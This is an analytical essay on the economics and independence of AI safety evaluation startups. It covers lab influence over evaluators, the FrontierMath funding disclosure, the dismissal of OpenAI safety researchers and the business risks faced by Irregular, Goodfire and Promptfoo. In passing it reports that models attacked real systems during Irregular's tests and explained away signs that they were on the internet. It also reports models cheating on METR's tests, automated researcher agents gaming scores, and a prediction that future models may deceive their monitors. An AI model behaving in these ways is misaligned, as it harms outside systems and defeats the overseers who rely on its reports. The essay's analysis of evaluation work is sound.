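The behaviour of the firms that worked under both systems is probably the most relevant finding for AI. It suggests that an evaluator's good character protects less than it seems to, because the same people may report differently when the customer can drop them. The figures from Gujarat don't carry over to AI, though. Auditors there measured known pollutants against a legal limit, and a second team could repeat the measurement a week later. AI evaluators often disagree about what to measure, and a second team would usually need the lab's consent to check the first team's work.

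AI evaluators may also have more to lose from sloppy work. They often publish under their own names for expert readers, whereas Gujarat's regulator thought the audits so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in markets with few auditors, but they say recent American experience shows that it isn't enough without regulation. The Gujarat plants cleaned up because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity, while a lab rarely faces comparable penalties for a bad report on its model.

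Labs, including OpenAI, often respond to the worry about lost contracts by promising that payment does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for favorable results, but the lab still decides whom to hire next time.

A startup could also reduce its dependence on any one lab by working for several. If it earns a fifth of its revenue from each of five labs, it can survive losing one. But Gujarat's auditors had many clients too, since each team could audit up to 15 plants a year. They still filed false reports, because plant owners all wanted lenient audits and a reputation for leniency brought in business. Duflo and colleagues also cite work by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at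 stake. Adding a different kind of customer may therefore help a startup stay independent more than adding another lab would.

An evaluator can have much more business at stake with a lab than the evaluation fee. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, would work inside Anthropic. Accenture already works with another part of Anthropic to get large companies to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Accenture could therefore risk a valuable sales partnership by writing a harsh report. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that funding for such work should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

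METR told CNBC that it took no payment from OpenAI for assessing the Hugging Face break-in. NPR reports that, apart from free use of the labs' computing power, METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. But METR has disclosed that this computing power and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the labs. A lab can therefore still threaten the access METR needs for its work, even though it can't threaten METR's income.

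### A scope chosen by the customer

A lab that grants access can decide which model an evaluator tests, for how long, and which records the evaluator can use. The evaluator may then answer the agreed question honestly and still leave readers with the wrong impression, because the question did not cover the worst risk.

SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, agreed to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days and reduced the scope of its work, but then got only four, according to NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, says at least 20 are often necessary. Evaluators can refuse bad terms but can seldom get better ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power.

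People inside OpenAI also disagreed about the scope of METR's Hugging Face investigation, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Mia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher there, argued that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. Both concerns were reasonable, but the company under investigation decided how to balance them.

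A lab can have an honest business reason for keeping outsiders away from one of the main safety questions, because the answer can also be a commercial secret. Some researchers fear that labs will adopt designs in which a model reasons for longer without writing its steps down, which would remove one of the best ways to catch it planning something harmful. But a model's design is among a lab's most valuable secrets, and Anthropic withholds details of model architecture even from METR's embedded team.

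A fixed fee does nothing about this. Having several lab customers helps a little, because a startup that can survive without a contract can more easily turn down one with a bad scope. It helps more if the evaluator chooses its own questions and publishes a list of those it could not answer, as Apollo Research will at OpenAI.

### Control over publication

A lab with the right to approve a report may rarely need to demand changes, because evaluators who expect lawyers to read the draft may leave out the awkward parts themselves. Approval does not always keep bad news out. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval and still reported that METR had caught the model cheating on its tests more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI asked for other changes.

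Evaluators sometimes accept tighter limits on publication in return for more access. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine its monitoring system. They saw internal code and documents and gave the company a 61-page report. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two groups could not independently disclose those redactions. Readers of the summary therefore could not judge how much they were missing. The pilot was probably still worth doing, since it exposed real weaknesses in the system.

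A contract can also hide who paid for the work. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems for testing models. OpenAI had funded it, but Epoch did not disclose this until 20 December. That day OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's role.

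Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote on the forum LessWrong in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding until around the launch of o3. It had also barred Epoch from saying that OpenAI could see much of the dataset. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch held back for independent checks. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the material it could see.

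There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the promise or that its funding made the problems easier. But for six weeks, readers could not take the funding into account when they judged the test. A guarantee of publication therefore needs to cover who paid and what the customer could see, as well as the findings. Anthropic's agreement with METR largely guarantees publication of the findings. Such a guarantee makes it hard for a lab to suppress a result, but it doesn't cover records the evaluator never saw, and a lab may share fewer records with an evaluator that has more freedom to publish.

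### People inside the lab

Labs are likely next employers for people who test AI models, so an evaluator who hopes to join one may hesitate to embarrass it. A lab can also weaken a small critic by hiring its best researchers. Friendships with lab staff may also make evaluators reluctant to criticise a lab. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some lab staff, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. It now has a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs.

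Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked in the nuclear industry, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths. A startup could ask staff to wait a year before joining a lab they have assessed. This would reduce the temptation to go easy on a possible employer, but it would also make hiring harder in a field of a few dozen organisations.

Staff who move from evaluators to labs can also become allies for outsiders. Mikita Balesni came to OpenAI from Apollo Research, and Korbak from the UK's AI Security Institute. In a 2025 paper they led before joining, they urged developers to preserve humans' ability to read a model's reasoning. Korbak became METR's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed both men and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team.

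OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company also said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in their public letter. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns but did not publish the specific violations.

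The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, as he wrote in a post carried by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting and failed to remove when she asked.

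The Wall Street Journal reports that the investigation followed a September article on the news site The Information, which gave details of a technique behind Astra. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal messages with him. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor for the Hugging Face investigation. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear, and Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders gave this as a reason for dismissing them. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies the leak, and all three researchers deny sharing confidential information.

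The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record, but he accepts that a company with good reasons might be unable to publish them. For an evaluator, the effect on the remaining staff may matter more than who is right. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. If he is right, employees will volunteer less, so a lab can reduce what an evaluator learns without changing the evaluator's contract. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how its staff may work with outside organisations.

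The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). METR was still among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. OpenAI limited which employees Apollo could approach under that programme, though no public evidence connects the limit with the dismissals. METR declined to comment on the dismissals when NPR asked, according to the report KJZZ carried. It may have been respecting confidentiality, but an evaluator that wants to keep its access also has a reason to stay quiet.

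### From safety tests to training material

Hobbhahn warned that startups could drift from their mission by selling to ordinary companies, which would pay for tests of weaker systems. Selling to labs can instead lead a startup to work on making the labs' models more capable.

A test of a dangerous ability often consists of a task, a simulated computer on which the model attempts it, and a program that scores the attempt. Reinforcement learning uses the same parts. A startup that has built 200 hacking tasks to test whether a model is dangerous could therefore sell similar ones to a lab team training the model to write better code. If the training team has more money than the buyers of safety tests, the startup hires people to fill that team's orders, and the safety tests get whatever time is left. The original tasks also become less useful as tests if the model has practised on them.

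*What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* reports that its author had heard for three years that evaluation companies do the labs' work for them and that automated research is just capability work. The author founded Coordinal Research, which works on automating safety research. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that people in AI safety differ from other entrepreneurs mainly in expecting very powerful AI and AI-driven research. If they try to make money from that expectation, he argued, they will often end up building those technologies or speeding them up.

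The post was partly a response to Mechanize, which Besiroglu and two other former Epoch researchers founded in 2025 to build simulated workplaces for training AI agents. Their move shows how easily people who build tests can switch to building training material. It isn't a case of an evaluator changing course under pressure from a customer, because they left Epoch to start the company.

Some training work serves safety, as when Apollo and OpenAI used training to reduce covert actions by models. A startup could ask whether the lab would still want the product if it made a model safer but no more capable. It could also promise in its contracts never to sell test tasks for training, though it would lose revenue. One commenter on the Coordinal post suggested that a startup could sell someone an option to buy it for a billion dollars, so that its owners would gain nothing from making it worth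 more than that. That might restrain a very successful company, but many startups will face the temptation much earlier, when they are short of cash.

### Lending a lab credibility

An evaluator with sound judgement can still do harm if its name makes a lab look safer than it is. Critics call this safety-washing. When a lab mentions the evaluator in the report that accompanies a new model, few readers check how long the test lasted or what it left out, and many assume that someone independent approved the release. Labs had more reason to cite evaluators after September 2026, when the companies that signed the White House Accord pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

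Readers who see only an evaluator's name may not realize that its test was rushed. SecureBio, for example, had four days with Astra. The public knows this because SecureBio disclosed it under AEF-1, which also covers conflicts of interest. Such disclosure is probably the best protection an evaluator can offer by itself, since careful readers can then give a rushed test less weight. Many evaluations come with much less detail. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that transparency was "quite poor overall right now".

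Evaluators can also reply that the lab would release the model anyway, so a short test is better than none. This argument is persuasive when the test finds something the lab can fix. It is weaker when the lab mainly wants to use the evaluator's name, because the evaluator could then insist on better terms, provided the lab can't easily find someone less demanding. Nobody seems to have measured how much an evaluator's name changes what regulators or customers believe, so the size of this harm is mostly a guess. The harm is probably smaller for startups that sell tools, since a lab that uses a company's software isn't claiming that the company approved its model.

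### Donors have interests too

For-profit founders can fairly reply that nonprofits also have to please their funders, some of whom owe their wealth to labs. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026. If much of the pledged money goes to AI safety, people with a stake in Anthropic could fund a large share of the outside scrutiny of the company.

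Funding could distort the work without any donor demanding a favourable finding. Groups whose tests fit into a lab's existing safety policy might find it easier to raise money than groups that want the lab to stop. Over several years the first kind would grow and the second would shrink, even if every researcher remained honest. A donor with Anthropic shares might also be happy to fund harsh criticism of OpenAI, so the bias could depend on which lab is under review.

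Still, a donor usually has less control than a customer. Donors don't normally choose the model, set the length of the test or approve the report, and a nonprofit can have many donors who disagree. Lab employees disagree too, and some may fund their employer's critics. METR's policy of taking no payment from AI companies' employees excludes one direct source of influence, though former employees and investors can also have wealth tied to a lab. Based on figures in CNBC's report, the commitments METR raised in six months of 2026 were about five times the $13.6 million in contributions it received in all of 2024. The new money makes it easier for METR to stop working with a lab, but losing a major donor would now do it more harm.

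### What each safeguard covers

| Safeguard | Pressure it removes or reduces | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Payment not tied to results | A reward for good news in the current contract | The lab can hire someone else next time |
| Several lab customers | Ruin if one lab leaves; some pressure to accept a bad scope | Labs may all prefer a lenient supplier |
| No payment from labs or their employees | Fear of losing fees | Dependence on access, free computing and donors |
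| Evaluator chooses its questions and lists the gaps | Much of the customer's control over scope | The lab still holds the records |
| Guaranteed publication, including of funding and redactions | Quiet suppression of findings | Self-censorship to keep access; narrow scope |
| Waiting period before joining a customer | The hope of an early job offer | Friendships and shared careers |
| Refusal to sell test tasks for training | The most direct drift into capability work | Investors' pressure for more revenue |
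| Published test conditions | Safety-washing, for readers who check | The test may still be too short |

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the Gujarat reform depended on the others. Without checks, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and still skipped the measurements. Checks alone would have had little effect while plants chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still have won work. A randomly assigned auditor could not have done a proper audit for a fee below its cost. A startup can adopt some of the safeguards in the table on its own and negotiate others with a lab, but only an outside authority can stop the lab from choosing who examines it.

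## Can a supplier to frontier labs build a lasting business?

A supplier to frontier labs has perhaps a dozen possible buyers, so losing one can wipe out a year's profit. Every lab also has the engineers and money to replace much of what it buys. Yet investors have valued the evaluation company Irregular at $450 million and Goodfire at $1.25 billion, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for four times that valuation.

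### The arithmetic of few buyers

A lab supplier's yearly revenue is the number of labs, times the share that buy, times the average spending per buyer. If there are 12 labs and half of them spend $4 million a year each, revenue is $24 million. If staff and computing cost $21 million, the supplier makes a profit of $3 million. The figure of 12 labs is Sacra's rough count of Surge's main customers, and the other figures are illustrative.

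If one lab leaves, revenue falls to $20 million and the supplier loses $1 million that year, because it can't quickly lay off specialists it will need for the next contract. The contracts are also unlikely to be equal. If the largest customer pays $10 million and the other five pay $2.8 million each, losing the largest leaves $14 million of revenue to cover $21 million of costs. The supplier then has to cut a third of its spending or raise money quickly.

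Suppose another startup earns the same $24 million from 2,400 ordinary companies that pay $10,000 each. If every customer of either startup independently has a one-in-ten chance of leaving in a given year, both startups lose a tenth of their revenue on average. Only the second can plan for that loss, because with so many customers its actual loss will be close to a tenth almost every year.

| | Six labs at $4 million each | 2,400 companies at $10,000 each |
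|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Loss in a particular year | Nothing (53% chance), $4 million (35%), or $8 million or more (11%) | Almost always between $1.9 million and $2.9 million |
| Possible replacements | Six labs that have so far not bought | Many thousands of companies |
| Revenue if every lab buys | $48 million | Not applicable |

The startup with 2,400 customers has to win about 240 new ones a year to stay the same size, or roughly one every working day, so it needs a sales team. The lab supplier saves money because it hardly needs one. But it can only double its revenue by signing up more labs, and after that it has to persuade the same labs to pay more.

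A lab can also use its size to push the price down. If the supplier grants a 20 per cent discount, it loses $800,000, more than a quarter of its profit. Refusing might cost it $4 million in revenue, so the supplier will probably agree unless the lab would struggle to replace it.

Safety suppliers don't seem to publish what labs pay them, so their valuations are the best clue to what investors expect. Irregular, which tests how well models can hack, has about 35 employees, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, a Romanian summary of CNBC's reporting. To justify its $450 million valuation at ten times yearly revenue, the multiple in the earlier venture-fund example, Irregular would need $45 million in yearly sales. If its four publicly known lab customers provided all of that, they would pay an average of over $11 million each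 per year. Labs can probably afford that, since they appear to pay Surge far more for training data.

### Tools that labs build or give away

A lab can build its own safety tools quickly, as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026. In July it learned that its models had broken into real computer systems during outside tests. By the end of August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had built a classifier that detects a model trying to escape from a test, blocks the action and alerts a human. It had also adapted the classifier for use in training. Earlier in the year, the company had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers, more than four times Irregular's entire staff, to security, reliability and privacy work. A startup that wants to sell monitoring software to Anthropic has to do better than people who know its training systems and can drop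 other projects when needed.

But the same post describes work that Anthropic had failed to keep up with. By the spring, it was producing reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train, faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged problems in over 10 per cent of the environments it was using. In some cases, automated monitors had given correct warnings, but human reviewers had dismissed them as false alarms. The company had also paid too little attention to what its models did in third-party tests. So a lab with excellent engineers may still buy help with checking, though a startup can't count on such a backlog lasting, since Anthropic responded to this one by rebuilding its review process.

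A lab can also release a tool for free, since it doesn't need to make money from it. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Petri, which runs simulated conversations with a model to draw out bad behaviour. A startup that charges for a similar service then risks losing its pricing power.

Companies other than the labs also offer free tools. The chipmaker Nvidia maintains Garak, a free scanner that tries known attacks on a model, such as jailbreaks and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the model will read). The market research firm Sacra argues in *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier* that Promptfoo, a startup with a similar scanner, therefore has to earn its money from dashboards, team features and continuous monitoring. This seems right for standard attacks, but a startup can still charge for the expertise to decide which attacks matter for a new model and to explain odd results,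 which a free scanner doesn't provide.

### Automated researchers

A lab may eventually be able to replace the expertise too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this at Anthropic with agents built on its Claude Opus 4.8 model. They chose ten familiar failures, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents at once worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train a small open model for about half an hour and get a score from a separate program. It then posted the result for the other four to build on. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one additional test from them entirely.

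For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to spend up to eight hours devising their own methods. The researchers averaged two and a half years in the field, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get there. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the hardware for training. One researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

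The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and the researchers counted the best one. The agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance.

In a further trial that was closer to a lab's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to improve an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, the checkpoint scored 65 per cent on a Petri test of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full safety training. Chen and colleagues warn that good scores on ten failures don't establish that a model is safe overall.

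A startup that sells fixes for well-known failures may soon have to compete with very cheap AI agents inside each lab. Startups that design tests could do better, at least for a while. When the agents tried to improve their score on a single test, the gains didn't carry over to other tests, so a lab needs several good tests for each failure. Chen and colleagues expect humans to choose or build these tests. They also point out that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is so new or rare that no one has written a test for it. But no one has shown that agents can't learn to write good tests.

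### Promptfoo and the price of neutrality

A lab can buy a supplier instead of competing with it. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run AI agents. Promptfoo's software attacks AI applications to find weaknesses such as data leaks and misuse of tools. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it and that teams at over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies relied on it. The company, which they founded in 2024, had 23 employees.

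OpenAI did not disclose what it paid for Promptfoo. The startup's previous valuation is also unclear. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* gives $86 million and Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) gives $119 million, though both cite the data company PitchBook. The deal appears to have closed, since Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI on its code repository page.

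Promptfoo mostly served deployers and OpenAI still bought it, so selling to other customers doesn't prevent a startup from being bought by a lab. A sale after two years may have been an excellent result for the founders and their investors, but it was a loss for a bank that wanted someone independent to test OpenAI's models. The founders promised to keep supporting models from many companies, and the software's open-source licence lets anyone copy and develop it, but the people who know it best now work for OpenAI.

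Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* suggests that companies using models from several labs may switch from Promptfoo to more neutral suppliers, such as Protect AI, SPLX and Noma Security, but it does not show that customers have left. Neutrality can also be hard to keep, because larger security companies have been buying such startups.

Promptfoo's product did outlast one of OpenAI's own. OpenAI (2026) said in June that it was winding down Evals, its built-in product for testing applications, and recommended that customers move to Promptfoo's free software. Any startup selling a similar tool now has to compete with free software backed by OpenAI.

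### Goodfire's decision to stay independent

Goodfire, an interpretability startup, had the chance to make the opposite choice. It raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to the text of SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026); the figure in the headline is wrong. B Capital led the round, and other investors included Salesforce Ventures and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

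Goodfire was relying on more than labs for its growth. Its partners included the Mayo Clinic (a large American hospital group) and the Arc Institute (a biology research centre). With another partner, Prima Mente, it had studied the internal workings of a biological model and identified a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease. It was also developing ways to change a model's behaviour by retraining specific parts of it, which is closer to what a lab would buy.

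That summer, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why its models had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published in November. The Chinese technology site ITHome, which summarised the report, adds that a senior OpenAI executive proposed either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial deal. The companies never agreed on a purchase. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run by staying independent and selling its technology to several AI developers. Goodfire is now working inside OpenAI under a contract.

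The account comes from unnamed people and describes a proposal that may never have become a formal offer. Still, the managers' reported reasoning is plausible. If OpenAI owned Goodfire, Google would have an obvious reason not to let Goodfire's staff watch a Google model being trained. So would Anthropic with its own models, although it had put $1 million into Goodfire in 2025, its first direct investment in another startup. A purchase might therefore have destroyed much of the business OpenAI was paying for, unless OpenAI mainly wanted the researchers and was happy for its rivals to lose access to them.

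Goodfire's owners took a considerable risk by staying independent. At ten times revenue, a $5 billion valuation would require sales of $500 million a year, or about $42 million from each of 12 labs. Goodfire has not published its revenue. To support that valuation, it would have to become a major expense for almost every lab, find many other customers, or convince investors to pay a much higher multiple.

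### When a supplier makes a mistake

A lab can also stop buying because something has gone wrong. Irregular runs simulated cyberattacks for labs, using models without their usual safeguards. Some of its test environments were accidentally connected to the internet, although the models had been told they weren't, and one scenario used an invented company name that matched a real website. In a few runs, models attacked real systems that they apparently took to be part of the exercise. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

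Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026, followed by OpenAI and Meta in August and Google in September. Irregular said that all the labs' disclosures stemmed from the same problem and that it had told all four labs in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). The table above assumes that customers leave independently, but a fault like this can threaten a supplier's contracts with every lab at once. A company with thousands of customers could also sell them all the same faulty product, but they would be less likely to all hear about it and react within a few weeks.

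Irregular then had to answer for the problem in public while its customers were still deciding what to disclose. In early August it would not say whether other clients were affected, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reports that when Irregular published its findings, security experts accused it of leaving key questions unanswered. Irregular said it had timed its account to follow its customers' statements, which is a reasonable way to treat customers but let the labs give their versions first. The critics had good reason to keep asking, since Google's incident did not become public until weeks later.

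Responsibility for the failure was shared. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests, which involve thousands of simulations. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment when it needed several layers of defence. It also thought its models had been reckless and had probably explained away signs that they were on the real internet. In a later assessment, Anthropic said its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

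Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and announced on 31 August that they had resumed. The halt also applied to evaluators other than Irregular, so some that had made no mistake presumably lost work. For the illustrative supplier with six labs, a six-week halt by one customer would cost about $460,000 if it charged by the test. If all six stopped at once, it would lose about $2.8 million, nearly its whole profit for the year.

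Anthropic also set new conditions for anyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the tests have to run without internet access. Before the tests, evaluators should have the model try to break out of the test environment under close supervision. During the tests, they should monitor it continuously and stop any run that goes beyond its permitted limits. These precautions are sensible, but a startup with 35 employees will find them harder to afford than a large consultancy would. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, argues that customers should also be able to find out months later whether their own tests used a faulty setup. Suppliers would then have to keep detailed records of every run.

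### Reasons a supplier might last

Irregular seems to have kept at least two of its most important customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both said after the incidents that they would continue to work with it, according to StartupCafe, which describes it as one of the few companies that specialise in advanced security tests of AI models. The incidents gave both labs a reason to switch if they could easily have found another supplier. They may have had other reasons to stay, such as needing Irregular's help with their investigations, and their public support doesn't mean they will renew their contracts. Still, this is decent evidence that scarce expertise can protect a supplier even after a very embarrassing failure.

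Neutrality is harder for a lab to copy than software. A lab can't give an outside opinion of itself, and customers would be unlikely to trust its ranking of its rivals' models. Suppliers of evaluations and audits benefit most from neutrality, because independence from the lab is part of what they sell. It matters less for a startup selling an internal debugging tool, whose customers mainly care whether the tool works. If that startup has worked with several labs, it may still recognise a problem that one lab is seeing for the first time, though confidentiality limits how much it can share.

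Labs might also increase their spending so quickly that the small number of buyers stops mattering much. If the six labs in the example doubled their spending every year, the supplier's revenue would rise from $24 million to $192 million in three years without any new customers. Demand is clearly growing. Anthropic has expanded its monitoring to cover most of the ways its staff use AI agents, and several labs now want outside evaluators. There are no public figures for how much of the extra money goes to startups.

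Rapid growth would also give labs more reason to replace their suppliers. A lab that pays $4 million a year for a useful service may not bother to build its own. If that bill doubled every year, the lab would be paying $32 million after three years, enough to employ more than a hundred specialists, assuming each costs $250,000 a year. A supplier would then be at risk if its main advantage was that the lab hadn't yet done the work itself. One that sells an independent judgement would be safer, as would one with enough revenue from hospitals, banks or other deployers to survive losing a lab.

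## Does what enterprises pay for reduce the gravest risks?

Hospitals, banks and other deployers buy AI safety products mainly to avoid ordinary losses, such as leaked customer records or a deleted database. The gravest risks, by contrast, include a model secretly working against its developers, tampering with the training of its successor or helping someone build a weapon. A startup that sells to deployers reduces those risks only if its product, or something it learns from selling the product, also helps prevent them.

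### What deployers buy

Companies worry a great deal about data leaks. An employee might paste confidential records into a chatbot, or an agent might upload them to a public site. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 34 per cent of respondents named leaks through generative AI as their main concern about the technology, up from 22 per cent a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of organisations that check the security of their AI tools rose from 37 to 64 per cent.

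Companies also buy filters against prompt injection, monitors for agents that break things, checks for false statements, and software that keeps the records a regulator may ask for. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* surveyed about 500 organisations. Of the respondents, 74 per cent considered inaccuracy a highly relevant risk, and 72 per cent considered cybersecurity one. But only about 8 per cent of the organisations reported an AI incident, and in nearly every category fewer companies were acting on a risk than recognised it. Many buyers are therefore worried about something that has not yet happened to them, and that worry may not be enough to get a budget approved.

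The market research firm Gartner (2026) expects the market for securing AI to reach $4.8 billion in 2027, under 2 per cent of the $300 billion computer security industry. It forecasts growth of 73 per cent for tools that control how employees use AI. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecasts much slower growth for the platforms companies use to comply with AI rules, from $492 million in 2026 to just over $1 billion in 2030.

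These are forecasts and opinion surveys, and both Gartner and McKinsey sell advice to companies that buy technology. Sales figures for safety products are hard to find, but investors expect demand. *Vinod Khosla wanted ‘every available dollar’ of Runlayer’s funding round* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that the startup Runlayer raised $30 million to govern companies' AI agents.

The best evidence of a growing need is probably the spread of agents. When Gartner (2025) polled 147 IT leaders in May 2025, 24 per cent had deployed a few agents and 4 per cent had deployed more than a dozen. A year later, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reported that 40 per cent of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27 per cent in 2025. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22 per cent. A startup that monitors agents should therefore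 expect most of its early customers to be large enterprises.

Many of those enterprises still plan to rely on people to check their agents' work. In a KPMG survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, nearly 60 per cent of businesses said employees would validate each of their agents' outputs. This may work for an agent that drafts ten letters a day, but a coding agent can take hundreds of actions a minute, according to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*, and nobody can check those one by one. Apollo benefits from this argument because it sells a monitor, but the point about speed is hard to dispute.

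### The transfer argument

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn bases his argument for serving this market on two premises. The first is that the systems he worries about will resemble today's. He expects AI that can automate research to be built the way current models are, with transformers (the standard design for language models), extensive initial training, and then reinforcement learning on increasingly long tasks. He thinks breakthroughs in memory and continual learning will add to this method rather than replace it. Tools built for today's agents would then need only modest changes. Some tools hardly depend on the method. For example, a rule about which files an agent may open works for any design. Hobbhahn also expects the code and commands a model sends to other systems to stay readable for longer than its reasoning.

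The other premise is that some problems that many customers pay to solve share a solution with the gravest ones. Hobbhahn concedes that the two sets of problems mostly don't overlap. But he thinks some methods work on both, so a startup could adapt a good system for catching data leaks to catch sabotage. He also thinks some fixes help with both, as when access controls meant for dishonest employees restrain a disobedient model. Ordinary failures happen all the time, so a startup can learn from them much faster than from rare cases of a model scheming.

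Hobbhahn's argument works only if both premises hold. He says people who think safety requires a theoretical breakthrough should reject it, and he is less sure that it applies to superintelligent systems. He thinks turning research into a product is a distraction if little transfers.

Research by Hobbhahn's own company casts some doubt on the first premise. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) predicts that future models will be much harder to align than current ones, because long reinforcement learning may push them towards subtle deception and resource-seeking. The company has made testing existing models its second priority, since those tests can't show what the next generation will do. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test, so a monitor that learned from careless agents might face agents that know about it and behave well until they see a gap. Hobbhahn can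 fairly reply that a monitor checks actions, which matter whatever the motive, but years of catching accidents are still weaker preparation for catching deceit than his argument needs.

### Watcher

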